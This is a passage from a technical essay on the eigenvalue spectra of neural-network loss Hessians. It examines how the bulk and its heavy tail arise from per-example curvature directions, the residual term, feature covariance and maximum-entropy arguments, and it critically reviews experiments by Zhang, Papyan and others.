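When the Hessian is computed on the training data, the parameters depend on the same examples that determine the curvature directions, so those directions may not behave like independent random vectors. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for a model trained by gradient descent, the bulk still follows a generalized Marchenko–Pastur law and the dependence on the training data affects the spectrum only through outliers. This supports the random model of the bulk, but the result does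 not cover a deep network that has memorized individual examples.

### Does the bulk disappear with more data?

How the bulk forms depends on whether new examples add new curvature directions. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* distinguishes the Hessian of a batch, the Hessian of the training set and the "true" Hessian, also called the population Hessian, which averages over the whole data distribution at the same parameters.

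If every example has its own curvature direction, perpendicular to all the others, the population Hessian has no bulk. In the earlier example, increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces each bulk eigenvalue from 0.003 to 0.00003. The number of bulk eigenvalues grows from 999 to 99,999, so their sum stays at about 3. As N grows without limit, each one tends to zero. This is finite-sample misalignment, in which the individual eigenvalues depend on the number of examples averaged.

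If the private parts come from a limited set of directions, new examples eventually repeat them. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular private directions and each one occurs in 1% of examples. The population Hessian then has 100 bulk eigenvalues of 3/100 = 0.03. More data cannot reduce them, because this bulk comes from variation in the population.

Random directions in D dimensions change from one case to the other as N grows. The table shows the bulk for D = 10,000, again with κ(1 − a) = 3.

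| Examples N | Nonzero bulk eigenvalues | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.0014 | 0.0052 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 0 | 0.0012 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00052 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.00024 | 0.00036 |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

When N is much smaller than D, the bulk eigenvalues shrink roughly as 1/N. Once N is much larger than D, they settle at κ(1 − a)/D. The bulk holds about 30% of the trace in every row, so we cannot tell from its share of the trace which kind of misalignment produced it. A better test is to measure the same network on more examples and check whether the eigenvalue at a given rank falls.

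Sampling can distort a spectrum even when examples outnumber dimensions. Liao and Mahoney ran simulations with 800 features and 6,000 examples. With squared error and independent features of variance 1, every eigenvalue of the population Hessian is 1. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of the sample Hessian would range from about 0.40 to 1.86 at those sizes. Sampling alone can therefore make curvature appear to differ by a factor of more than 4.

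Large eigenvalues are more reliable than those in the bulk. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) treats a batch Hessian as the true Hessian plus a random fluctuation, and argues that only the sharp directions retain information about the true loss. In the shared-plus-private example, 1,000 examples recover the shared direction almost perfectly, but the bulk eigenvectors depend on which examples were drawn.

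*Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) uses the same decomposition, with a fluctuation that must shrink as the batch grows. One possibility in the paper is that the true Hessian has only a few nonzero eigenvalues, because the data distribution does not become more complicated as the network gets larger. The paper's model is more general and also allows many smaller eigenvalues. Random matrix theory does not determine which form is correct for a trained network.

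By this test, the language model of Meterez and colleagues has a population bulk. When they used ten times as much data, the eigenvalues in its tail barely changed. Those eigenvalues would have fallen about tenfold if the directions had been purely private.

The training loss is an average over a fixed set of N examples, so the bulk eigenvalues κ(1 − a)/N caused by finite-sample misalignment are a real part of its Hessian, and they affect the optimizer. Measuring the Hessian on only a subset of the training set overestimates them. If the training set has 50,000 examples with private directions, the true bulk eigenvalues in the example are 0.00006, but a measurement on 1,000 training examples gives 0.003.

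"More data" can mean adding examples to the average at fixed parameters, as in the calculations above, or training a new network on a larger dataset. Training a new network also changes the parameters, and with them every κ_p and u_p. Even at fixed parameters, the Hessian on new data may differ from the Hessian on the training data. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) found that the training and test Hessians of image classifiers clearly differed in magnitude, although both were averages over examples.

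### Several eigenvalues per example

In a softmax classifier with C classes, the Gauss–Newton term of one example can have up to C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues rather than one. The Gram matrix K can represent them by including several vectors per example. Papyan uses C vectors per example, so K has NC rows and columns for N examples, or 10,000 of each for 1,000 examples and ten classes.

Whether one direction per example is a good approximation depends on how the network distributes probability among the wrong classes. In the ten-class case from the previous section, nine wrong classes share a probability of 0.01 equally, and the output gradients are perpendicular and equally long. The leading eigenvalue is then only about 55% of the example's trace. If the 0.01 all went to a single wrong class, the example would have only one nonzero eigenvalue. With squared error on the raw outputs, all ten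 eigenvalues would be equal.

Even if all the examples in a class had identical per-sample Hessians, averaging would leave the eight smaller eigenvalues in place, and these can add to the bulk. They come from differences between outputs rather than between examples, so a bulk is not by itself evidence of misalignment.

### Negative curvature

The model also leaves out the residual term, which can have negative eigenvalues. Suppose one example has curvature 1 along u, another has curvature −1 along w, and the angle between u and w is φ. The average of their Hessians has eigenvalues ½ sin φ and −½ sin φ. The two curvatures cancel at 0° and leave eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5 at 90°. The trace is zero at every angle, but the eigenvalues grow in magnitude with the misalignment. A fixed trace therefore limits the size of the bulk only when there is no negative curvature.

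Random signs also change how quickly the bulk shrinks as data is added. Suppose each example has curvature of size ν, with a random sign, along a random direction in D dimensions. The population average is then zero. When the number of examples N is much larger than D, the eigenvalues of the sample average lie between about −2ν/√(DN) and 2ν/√(DN). Four times as much data halves this range, so the bulk shrinks more slowly than the one private positive curvature produces when examples are few.

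The residual term can be too large to ignore. Papyan separated the Gauss–Newton and residual terms in VGG11, a network with 28 million parameters. On MNIST training data, the Gauss–Newton term's bulk was much smaller than the Hessian's, and most of the Hessian's bulk came from the residual term. On test data, the Gauss–Newton term's bulk was closer in size to the Hessian's. When he trained the network on CIFAR-10, the Gauss–Newton term grew to a peak and then shrank until it was negligible compared with the residual term. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* also attributes the bulk largely to the residual term.

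In VGG11, the residual term's spectrum on test data was almost perfectly symmetric around zero. Curvatures with random signs would produce this pattern, but a population Hessian could also have a symmetric spectrum, so the symmetry does not show that the bulk would disappear with more data.

These results limit what the positive model can explain in a whole network, but they don't rule it out for a single layer. The residual term vanishes within each of the fully connected ReLU layers that Zhang and colleagues studied. For cross-entropy loss, the Gram matrix with several vectors per example therefore describes each layer's spectrum exactly, and the version with one vector per example approximates it.

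## What makes the bulk heavy-tailed?

Misaligned examples produce a bulk. If they all have equal curvature and random private directions, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives this bulk a sharp upper edge. Measured spectra fall slowly over a long range of ranks, so some bulk directions must have much higher curvature than others. One possible reason is that some examples have far more curvature than others. Another is that many examples share some directions and few share others. A third is that the features that determine a network's outputs already vary more in some directions than in others. A short calculation shows that each of these can produce a power law. Two more general theories, one based on maximum entropy and the other on random matrices, derive heavy tails without describing individual examples.

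### Unequal curvature

If every example has one private direction, perpendicular to all the others, the nonzero eigenvalues are κ_p/N, so the spectrum copies the distribution of the curvatures κ_p across examples. If the fraction of examples with curvature above x is proportional to x^(−τ), a fraction i/N of them have at least the curvature of the i-th steepest example. Solving for that curvature and dividing by N gives

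λ_i ∝ N^(1/τ − 1) i^(−1/τ).

The rank exponent is 1/τ, so the tail exponents of 0.96 and 0.65 that Meterez and colleagues measured would require τ to be about 1.04 and 1.54.

Curvature varies across examples partly because the model's confidence varies. In a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, an example's curvature is π(1 − π) times the squared length of the gradient of its log-odds, where π is the predicted probability of one class. The factor π(1 − π) falls from 0.25 at π = 0.5 to about 0.001 at π = 0.999, a 250-fold drop.

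A power law requires both a wide range of values and the right number of examples at each level. For confident predictions, π(1 − π) is close to the probability of the less likely class. For a rank exponent of 1, the number of examples where this probability exceeds 0.1 would therefore have to be about a tenth of the number where it exceeds 0.01. If log-odds were spread evenly between 0 and 7, the eigenvalues would fall roughly exponentially with rank. Gradient lengths also vary between examples, and with squared error this variation is the only source of unequal curvature in the Gauss–Newton term of a network with one output.

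Unequal curvature also complicates the data-size test from the previous section, which assumed equal curvatures. With τ = 1, N disappears from the formula above, so the eigenvalue at a given rank does not depend on the amount of data. A larger sample contains more examples with extreme curvature, which exactly offsets the dilution. With a rank exponent of 0.96, ten times as much data would lower each eigenvalue by only 9%.

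The stable Gauss–Newton tail that Meterez and colleagues found therefore rules out private directions with equal curvatures, but not ones whose curvatures follow a power law with τ near 1. The earlier conclusion that their model has a population bulk depends on the curvatures being roughly equal. If curvature has an upper limit, the offset eventually ends, because more data lowers the eigenvalues once a sample contains many of the steepest possible examples.

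Overlap between examples' directions weakens the effect of unequal curvature. If a million examples have random directions in 10,000 dimensions, about 100 examples' worth of curvature falls on each dimension, and averaging evens out most of the differences. A single example would need about 100 times the average curvature to double the eigenvalue along its direction. Averaging evens out less if the steepest examples have similar directions. Zhang and colleagues report a link between the size and direction of curvature that makes such alignment plausible.

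### Unequal sharing

Now let every example have the same curvature κ, but let a fraction f_j of the examples share direction j. If the directions are perpendicular, then

λ_j = κf_j,

so fractions proportional to 1/j give eigenvalues proportional to 1/j. This is an illustration, not an established cause of the measured tails.

The sum of 1/j over ten million directions is about 16.70, so the fractions sum to 1 if f_j is about 1/(16.7j). The steepest direction then belongs to 6% of the examples, and the 8,192nd to about seven in a million. The sum over the first 8,192 ranks is 9.59, so those eigenvalues make up about 57% of the trace. A spectrum can therefore have a long, slowly falling tail even when fewer than 0.1% of the directions contain more than half the curvature.

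Word frequencies give a reason to expect fractions like these. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the j-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/j. In a well-calibrated language model, a token's average predicted probability matches its frequency, so the curvature within its row of the unembedding matrix should be larger for common tokens. But those rows can explain only the head of the spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured, not its tail.

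In its simplest form, the illustration also fails to explain that tail. In a sample of 10 million examples, direction j would occur about 600,000/j times on average. Beyond rank 600,000, most directions would occur once or not at all, and those that occurred once would all have the same eigenvalue, κ/10,000,000. The spectrum would flatten into a step, but Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvalues kept falling up to rank 10 million. If unequal sharing is the cause, each token must contribute many directions, which a softmax over 8,192 outputs allows.

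In deeper networks, a class's eigenvalue need not be proportional to its share of the examples. Singh and colleagues derived a formula for linear networks with whitened inputs that gives one eigenvalue of Lα_i^(1 − 1/L) for each class, where L is the number of layers and α_i is the class's share of the examples. With four layers, a class ten times as common has an eigenvalue 5.6 times as large, and class shares proportional to 1/i would give these eigenvalues a rank exponent of 0.75. The formula is exact only in a simplified setting, but it shows that the exponent can depend on the network as well as the data.

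### Features with a broad covariance

A tail can also arise when every example contributes to every direction, but by very different amounts. Liao and Mahoney analyse this case for models with a single output wᵀx. The Hessian is

H = (1/N) Σ g_p x_p x_pᵀ,

where x_p contains the features of example p and g_p is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. They assume Gaussian features with mean μ and covariance matrix C, and let the number of features D and the number of examples N grow in proportion. They prove that the limiting spectrum then depends only on the ratio D/N, the distribution of g and the eigenvalues of C.

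When examples far outnumber features, H approaches C multiplied by the average of g, plus a matrix of rank at most three. This matrix depends only on the mean μ and the vectors Cw and Cw\*, where w\* contains the parameters that generated the labels. The bulk therefore has the same shape as the spectrum of the feature covariance C, and if the eigenvalues of C fall as i^(−s), so do those of H.

The theorem also states when the bulk has an upper edge: both g and the eigenvalues of C must stay bounded as D grows. Liao and Mahoney assume the bound on the eigenvalues of C. Logistic loss keeps g bounded because g = π(1 − π) never exceeds ¼. With the exponential loss exp(−yh), where h is the output and y is 1 or −1, g follows a log-normal distribution and the bulk has no edge. In Liao and Mahoney's simulations, logistic loss gave a spectrum close to a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law, while exponential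 loss gave a much longer tail.

Those simulations probably understate how much logistic curvature varies in a trained network. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of 1, so g lay between about 0.11 and 0.25 for 95% of examples. A trained network can assign a probability of 0.999, where the log-odds are about 7 and g is about 0.001. A spectrum with an upper edge can also follow a power law over a limited range, since it can fall slowly for several orders of magnitude below its largest value.

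The same theory describes when the bulk splits. In simulations where half the features have variance 1 and half have variance 2, the spectrum has a single bulk. Raising the second variance to 4 splits it into two. A covariance matrix with many different variances can therefore give a continuous tail, while one with a few well-separated groups of variances gives several bulks.

A large enough feature mean produces one outlier, and the parameters w can produce another even when the mean is zero. With logistic loss, this second outlier lies below the bulk. As w gets longer, the outlier separates from the bulk and then moves back towards it, even though its eigenvector becomes steadily more aligned with w. In phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from squared measurements, the corresponding outlier can lie above the bulk, but only if extreme values of g are limited. Otherwise g is unbounded,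 and an eigenvalue that looks isolated in a small simulation eventually merges with the bulk as the problem grows.

### Do networks inherit their tails from the data?

In a deep network, the relevant features are output gradients, which depend on the inputs, the weights and the architecture. An explanation based on the data must therefore show that a power law in the inputs survives the network's layers. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove this for one random layer. They start with Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues fall as j^(−α), with α above 1. They multiply the inputs by a random matrix and apply a polynomial of degree p to each entry. The covariance eigenvalues of the result are proportional, up to constant factors, to

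(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

for nearly all ranks j. The exponent is the same as in the inputs, apart from a logarithmic correction.

In their experiments, the covariance of CIFAR-10 images had a rank exponent of 1.35 between ranks 11 and 200. After training, the last layer's exponent was 1.40 for a ResNet-20, 1.46 for a simpler convolutional network and 1.53 for a fully connected one. Random fully connected networks instead flattened the spectrum layer by layer.

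These exponents describe hidden activations, not curvature. K-FAC connects the two approximately by multiplying activation eigenvalues by gradient eigenvalues. If the two sets fall as i^(−a) and j^(−b), counting the products above a given size shows that they fall with the smaller exponent, so exponents of 1.4 and 2 give 1.4. Within one layer, a rank exponent of 0.96 would therefore require the activations or the gradients to have an exponent of roughly 0.96 or less. The image exponents are all larger than that, although activations in language models may behave differently.

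Hodgkinson and colleagues describe the inheritance hypothesis as "power-law in, power-law out". In their version, the trained matrix is Σ^(1/2)MΣ^(1/2), where Σ is a covariance matrix with a power-law tail and M is a random matrix with a lighter tail. The product has the same tail exponent as Σ. They also cite measurements in which different architectures trained on the same dataset have different exponents, and conclude that the architecture must contribute as well as the data.

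The cited measurements are of weight matrices, so they are only indirect evidence about Hessians. Small differences between fitted exponents would also be weak evidence against inheritance. Paquette and colleagues found that the logarithmic correction alone can change a fitted exponent by up to 0.25 in a single layer, more than the spread between their three trained networks.

Deng and colleagues also challenge the view that uneven curvature comes mainly from the data covariance. But the nonzero eigenvalues in their example take only two values, so the example does not explain a long tail.

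In *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Calvo (2026) tries to derive the decay from gradients instead. The paper takes the singular values of a layer's average gradient and measures the curvature along the corresponding directions. If the singular values fall as k^(−γ) and curvature is proportional to the singular value raised to the power α, then curvature falls as k^(−αγ). Across 93 layers, the product αγ matched the directly fitted exponent with a median error of about 2%.

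The agreement shows that the two fitted power laws are consistent, but not why either holds. The curvatures are also not eigenvalues unless the gradient directions are eigenvectors. The fits typically use the top 20 directions in a layer, so they reveal little about a tail with millions of eigenvalues. Even for the gradient singular values, Calvo found that a log-normal curve usually fitted better than a power law.

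### The maximum-entropy argument

Xie and colleagues derive a power law without describing the data or the network. Their argument, which Tang and colleagues extend to language models, has three premises:

1. The eigenvalues can be treated as draws from a probability density ρ(λ).
2. Among the densities that meet the known constraints, the right one has the greatest entropy, −∫ρ ln ρ dλ.
3. Apart from the requirement that ρ integrates to 1, the only constraint is a fixed average of ln λ.

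The third premise has a geometric meaning. Near a minimum with positive curvature, the region where the loss stays below a given level is an ellipsoid, whose half-width along each eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ. Its volume is proportional to the product of these widths, so fixing the average of ln λ fixes the volume. To maximize the entropy under this constraint, add a multiplier β for the average of ln λ and set the derivative with respect to ρ to zero. The result is

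ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−β).

The derivation is valid, but it does not predict the exponent. If the power law starts at a smallest eigenvalue λ_min and β is above 1, the average of ln(λ/λ_min) is 1/(β − 1), which is the rank exponent s. A rank exponent of 1 means the geometric mean of the fitted eigenvalues is e (about 2.7) times the smallest. The constraint and the exponent determine each other, so obtaining either requires measuring the spectrum.

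The form of the density also depends on the constraint. Fixing the average of λ, and hence the trace, gives an exponential density. Fixing the averages of both λ and ln λ gives a power law with an exponential cutoff, as *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes* (2019) notes for maximum-entropy models in general. Fixing the average and variance of ln λ gives a log-normal. A maximum-entropy argument can therefore lead to any of the distributions that are hard to tell apart in measured spectra. Favouring the power law requires an independent reason why training fixes the volume of the low-loss region but not the trace or the spread of ln λ.

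Xie and colleagues found that untrained networks fail their power-law test, as do some networks that are narrow or were trained with large batches or noisy labels. The premises do not involve training, width, batch size or labels, so they cannot predict these failures. Adding the premise that only well-trained networks reach maximum entropy would require a way to recognize such networks without looking at their spectra. Meterez and colleagues found the same tail exponent at batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, which suggests that batch size affects the largest eigenvalues more than the far tail.

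Tang and colleagues also derive a robust, low-dimensional subspace from the power law. Such a subspace should exist because the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues shrink quickly with rank. If λ_i = λ₁/i, the gap after rank i is λ₁/(i(i + 1)), which is λ₁/2 after the first eigenvalue but only about λ₁/10,000 after the hundredth. A small change to the matrix therefore barely rotates the leading eigenvectors but can mix those further down. Any matrix with this spectrum would have a stable subspace, so finding one would not support the maximum-entropy explanation over the others.

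### Random matrices with structure

Hodgkinson and colleagues generalize the entropy approach. They model training as a balance between lowering the loss and staying close to the network's initial random distribution. From this they derive a probability density for trained feature matrices, which include the matrix of inner products between output gradients. They then ask how structure in such a matrix affects its eigenvalues.

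Hodgkinson and colleagues base their answer on eigenvalue repulsion. Two eigenvalues of an unstructured random symmetric matrix rarely lie very close together, because the joint density contains a factor |λ_i − λ_j| for each pair. Restricting the matrix to a structured form makes its eigenvectors less random and leaves fewer of these factors. The paper approximates this by raising every factor to the power r/N, where N here is the size of the matrix and r is the parameter they call κ. The value of r is N for an unstructured matrix and 0 for a diagonal matrix, whose diagonal entries are its eigenvalues and can be independent.

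As N grows with r held fixed, the upper edge of the bulk disappears and the density falls as a power law with exponent

β = 1 + (r/2)(1/γ − 1),

where γ is a second parameter between 0 and 1. Smaller values of r give heavier tails. The individual matrix entries do not need to be heavy-tailed.

The formula lets us check which structures would produce tails as heavy as those measured. For 1,000 examples and ten outputs, a matrix of separate 10 × 10 blocks has r ≈ 9, which gives a rank exponent of 0.22 when γ = ½. A matrix whose eigenvectors have the Kronecker form assumed by K-FAC has r ≈ 100, which gives 0.02 at the same γ. Both tails are much lighter than the measured ones. A rank exponent of 1 would need r = 2 at this γ, or γ ≈ 0.98 for the Kronecker form. Because r and γ can both vary, the model can fit many exponents, and it predicts one only if r and γ are estimated independently of the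 tail.

The model also applies to Hessians only when the loss is squared error and the training loss is near zero, because the residual term then vanishes and the Hessian has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the matrix of output-gradient inner products. Language models do not meet these conditions. Hodgkinson and colleagues compared their theory with the small eigenvalues of the output-gradient matrix in three image classifiers and with the weight matrices of a small AlexNet, but did not fit the tail of a measured Hessian spectrum.

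### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms can produce the same average Hessian, so measuring its spectrum more accurately would not distinguish them. To test for unequal curvature, one could divide each per-sample Gauss–Newton matrix by its trace before averaging. This gives every example the same total curvature without changing the directions of that curvature. If the tail became much shorter, differences in total curvature would be its main cause. A narrower test would replace the softmax matrix A with the identity at the same parameters, which removes the effect of confidence but keeps differences in gradient length.

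One could distinguish private directions from shared ones by computing tail eigenvectors on half of the examples and measuring the curvature along them on the other half. The curvature should stay nearly the same if both halves share the directions, and fall sharply if each direction belongs to a single example. Unlike the eigenvalue at a fixed rank, this comparison works even when private curvatures follow a power law.

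Unequal sharing and a broad feature covariance both pass that test, but they differ in how many examples contribute to each direction. With Gaussian features of mean zero and equal values of g, the 10% of examples with the most curvature along an eigenvector contribute about 44% of its eigenvalue. In the sharing illustration, 0.006% of examples contribute the entire eigenvalue at rank 1,000. Computing vᵀh_pv for individual examples along a single tail eigenvector v could distinguish the two.

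If the Hessian inherits its tail from the data, its exponent should change when the same architecture is trained on inputs with different covariance exponents. An effect of architecture should appear as differences between networks trained on the same data. If reduced repulsion between eigenvalues causes the tail, as in the random-matrix model, close pairs of neighbouring eigenvalues should be much more common than in an unstructured random matrix. One could check this in networks small enough for exact eigenvalues to be computed. The maximum-entropy argument has no comparable test until it includes a way to calculate the average of ln λ without first measuring the spectrum.

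## Does the bulk of real networks come from misaligned examples?

Some misalignment is unavoidable in the Gauss–Newton term. In the language model that Meterez and colleagues studied, each next-word prediction contributes at most 8,191 nonzero eigenvalues to this term, yet they measured its spectrum down to rank 10 million. At least 1,221 predictions must therefore curve the loss in different directions. This count does not show whether each example's leading direction is enough to produce the bulk, or whether differences between examples explain the bulk's slow decay. It also does not apply to the residual term, which can have thousands of nonzero eigenvalues for a single example.

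The most direct test of leading directions is in a paper that Zhang and colleagues posted in February 2026. They decomposed the per-sample Hessians of small image classifiers, restricting each Hessian to one layer to make this practical.

### Per-sample Hessians in one layer

Zhang and colleagues trained networks without biases or batch normalization on MNIST or CIFAR-10, using plain stochastic gradient descent and 2,000 or 5,000 images per class. In the fully connected networks, the layer they analyzed connects two sets of 50 hidden units, so its block of the Hessian has 2,500 rows and columns. In the convolutional networks, it connects 128 features to 20 hidden units and has 2,560 weights. Training accuracy reached 100% with cross-entropy and passed 95% with squared error.

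Such a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, and the weights affect an example's loss only through the product z = Wa. The per-sample Hessian is therefore

h_p = aaᵀ ⊗ S,

where S contains the second derivatives of the example's loss with respect to z. Its leading curvature direction combines a with the leading eigenvector b of S. For two examples p and q, this gives

u_p·u_q = cos(a_p, a_q) × cos(b_p, b_q).

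Two examples can have different leading directions because the layer receives different inputs or because the loss responds differently to the layer's outputs. If the cosine between the inputs and the cosine between the loss responses are both 0.8, the cosine between the leading directions is 0.64.

### The suppression experiment

Zhang and colleagues fully decomposed the per-sample Hessians of 200 examples. They kept each Hessian's first eigenvalue, multiplied the others by 0.00001, and averaged the resulting matrices. The global curvature hardly changed, whether the loss was cross-entropy or squared error. When each example keeps only one direction, the average can have more than one sizeable eigenvalue only if those directions differ. The experiment supports the rank-one model for these layers, but it does not separate differences between classes from differences between images of the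 same class.

According to the captions and the formula in an appendix, the figures show the curvature of the modified matrix along each eigenvector v_i of the original Hessian. These values are the matrix's diagonal entries in the original eigenbasis, although the appendix describes them as eigenvalues. The two can be very different. If a single example has curvature 2 along the direction halfway between v₁ and v₂, both diagonal entries are 1, but the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.

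Diagonal entries are still the right way to find where the original curvature comes from. The eigenvalue λ_i equals v_iᵀHv_i, which sums contributions from every example and every per-sample eigenvector. The experiment shows that the leading eigenvectors supply most of this sum. It does not show that the spectrum keeps its shape, and the far end of the spectrum probably does not. With ten classes and cross-entropy, 200 examples can produce up to 1,800 nonzero eigenvalues, but after the suppression at most 200 can be large. The diagonal entries can stay smooth well beyond rank 200 because each of the 200 directions overlaps with many of the old eigenvectors.

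It is also hard to tell how much curvature the smaller eigenvalues contributed. The plots have logarithmic axes, where reducing a value by 45% moves a point only about a quarter of the distance between successive powers of ten. Zhang and colleagues report that the first eigenvalue contributes over 80% for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, but this is its share of the sum of squared eigenvalues, and squaring gives large eigenvalues more weight. In the earlier ten-class example with equally likely wrong classes, the leading eigenvalue makes up about 92% of the sum of squares but only 55% of the trace.

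### Replacing curvatures with their mean

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the size of an example's leading eigenvalue is related to its direction. According to the main text, they replaced the leading eigenvalues with their mean. According to the appendix, they did this only for "stiff" examples, whose leading eigenvalue exceeds a set fraction of the largest one in the sample, and multiplied the leading eigenvalues of all the other examples by 0.001.

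| Fully connected network | Threshold, as a share of the largest leading eigenvalue | Stiff examples out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 0.1% | 36 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 5% | 20 |
| MNIST, squared error | 5% | 33 |

The curvature along the old eigenvectors changed only slightly with squared error, but with cross-entropy it changed somewhat on MNIST and a great deal on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that under cross-entropy, examples with large curvature also tend to have particular curvature directions, while under squared error the size and direction of an example's curvature are nearly independent. They leave the reason for this difference open.

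The conclusion is plausible, but the step both equalizes the stiff examples and almost removes the rest, so either change could have distorted the cross-entropy results. Setting all 200 leading eigenvalues to the same value would separate the two effects.

The table also gives evidence of unequal curvature, one proposed cause of heavy tails. In the CIFAR-10 network, 164 of the 200 examples had a leading eigenvalue no larger than a thousandth of the largest. If the leading eigenvalues followed a power law in rank, the three counts would correspond to rank exponents of roughly 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9. One count per network can't establish a power law, but it rules out the equal curvatures assumed in the simplest model.

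### Gradient noise and the average of h_p²

Zhang and colleagues designed the suppression experiment to explain a relation between curvature and gradient noise. The Hessian is the average of h_p, while the covariance of the noise is approximately proportional to the average of h_p². Their derivation uses an identity called activity–weight duality, from earlier work by Feng, Zhang and Tu:

1. Take two random batches and pair each example in the first with an example of the same class in the second, choosing pairs whose inputs to the layer are close.
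2. Replacing an example with its partner changes the layer's input from a to a + Δa. A small change in the weights, ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/|a|², has the same effect on Wa and so on the loss.
3. The partner's gradient is therefore approximately the first example's gradient plus h_pΔw, where Δw is ΔW written as a vector.
4. The difference between the two batch gradients is then approximately the average of h_pΔw. If the weight changes are uncorrelated between examples and equally large in the relevant directions, the noise covariance is

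C ≈ (σ²/2B) × (1/N) Σ h_p²,

where B is the batch size and σ² is the variance of the weight changes along each direction.

The approximation requires close pairs and small per-sample gradients, so it suits the end of training. Zhang and colleagues checked that the terms they dropped were small by then. They also found that C is nearly diagonal in the eigenbasis of H. In a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average normalized off-diagonal entry was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of C.

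They then fitted C_ii ∝ H_ii^γ, with both diagonals taken in the eigenbasis of H. The exponent γ relates C to H and is separate from the rank exponent of either matrix. The ranges below cover networks trained on three, six and ten classes.

| Network | γ with cross-entropy | γ with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.14–1.22 | 0.96–1.07 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.31–1.38 | 0.98–1.03 |
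| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.27–1.51 | 1.00–1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.08–1.10 | 1.00–1.04 |

Exponents computed from the average of h_p² differ from these measured values by at most 0.07. Cross-entropy gives the larger exponent for every architecture and dataset, but the gap is small for the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks.

Zhang and colleagues prove that γ lies between 1 and 2 if no per-sample Hessian has negative eigenvalues. For a unit eigenvector v of H with eigenvalue λ, the proof amounts to

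λ² ≤ average of |h_pv|² ≤ κ_max λ,

where κ_max is the largest per-sample eigenvalue. The first inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The second holds because κ² ≤ κ_max κ for every eigenvalue κ between 0 and κ_max. These inequalities force γ into the range only if the power law continues to arbitrarily small λ, so a fitted value of 0.96 over a limited range does not contradict them.

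For cross-entropy in a single ReLU layer, the condition on negative eigenvalues holds throughout training, because each per-sample block is a Gauss–Newton term. It can fail for squared error when that loss is applied to softmax probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues did. With two classes and a probability π for the correct one, the second derivative of this loss with respect to the log-odds is 2π(1 − π)²(3π − 1), which is negative when π is below ⅓.

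### What the exponents reveal about misalignment

The average of h_p² measures disagreement between examples. Along the eigenvector v,

average of |h_pv|² = λ² + average of |(h_p − H)v|².

If all the per-sample Hessians are the same, the last term is zero and γ is exactly 2. With γ = 1.4, a thousandfold drop in λ lowers λ² by a factor of a million but C by a factor of only about 16,000, so disagreement is much larger relative to λ² in directions of low curvature. This is good evidence that the small eigenvalues come from curvature that examples do not share, and it doesn't depend on the suppression experiment.

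The measured values of γ are closer to 1 than to 2, so the heavy tail in these layers cannot come entirely from examples with unequal curvature in separate directions. If every example had its own perpendicular direction, λ_i would be κ_i/N and the average of h_p² along that direction would be κ_i²/N, or Nλ_i², which again gives γ = 2. If all examples had the same curvature and the directions differed only in how many examples shared them, γ would be 1.

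For γ above 1, different examples must supply the curvature in different parts of the spectrum. The ratio C_ii/H_ii is proportional to the average curvature of the contributing examples, weighted by their contributions. With γ = 1.4, this average falls by a factor of about 16 when λ falls by a factor of 1,000. Low-curvature directions therefore get a larger share of their curvature from examples that have little curvature themselves.

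### The heavy tail is assumed, not derived

Zhang and colleagues attribute the heavy tail to misalignment in one sentence, in the appendix proof of Proposition 5.4. The proposition gives conditions under which γ approaches 1, one of which is that the examples' dominant directions are aligned except for tiny fluctuations. They describe the bulk eigenvalues that these fluctuations produce as the "source of heavy-tailed spectrum".

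The proof uses the fluctuations only to show that C and H are proportional. It does not derive a rank exponent, and the paper reports no measurements of the angles between examples' leading directions. Random fluctuations of equal size produce a bulk with a sharp upper edge, as the Marchenko–Pastur calculation showed. A heavy tail would require a particular distribution of fluctuations, which Zhang and colleagues do not specify.

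It is also doubtful that the fluctuations in the leading directions are "tiny". If each example has one dominant eigenvalue and all the leading directions nearly coincide, the Hessian has one large eigenvalue. But Zhang and colleagues estimated that the convolutional CIFAR-10 network had about 20 dominant directions, so the leading directions must differ substantially, at least between groups of examples. The fluctuations might still be small within a group, and the 200 decompositions already contain the vectors needed to check this.

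| Claim | Basis in the paper |
|---|---|
| Leading directions supply most of the curvature along the old eigenvectors | Measured on 200 examples |
| Noise covariance follows the average of h_p² | Derived with approximations and checked |
| Size and direction of curvature are linked under cross-entropy | Inferred from the mean-replacement experiment |
| Small differences in direction cause the heavy tail | Assumed |

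### Papyan's experiments with the residual term

Experiments on whole networks suggest that the bulk has a different source, the residual term. In Papyan's measurements of VGG11 on MNIST, removing the residual term shrank the bulk but left the outliers in roughly the same places, while removing the Gauss–Newton term eliminated the outliers. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* presents the same result as a "knockout" test, which attributes a feature of a spectrum to a matrix if subtracting that matrix makes the feature disappear.

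Papyan found that the upper end of the bulk came from the residual term on training images and from the Gauss–Newton term on test images. On CIFAR-10, the Gauss–Newton term peaked during training at about the epoch when the training error stopped falling quickly.

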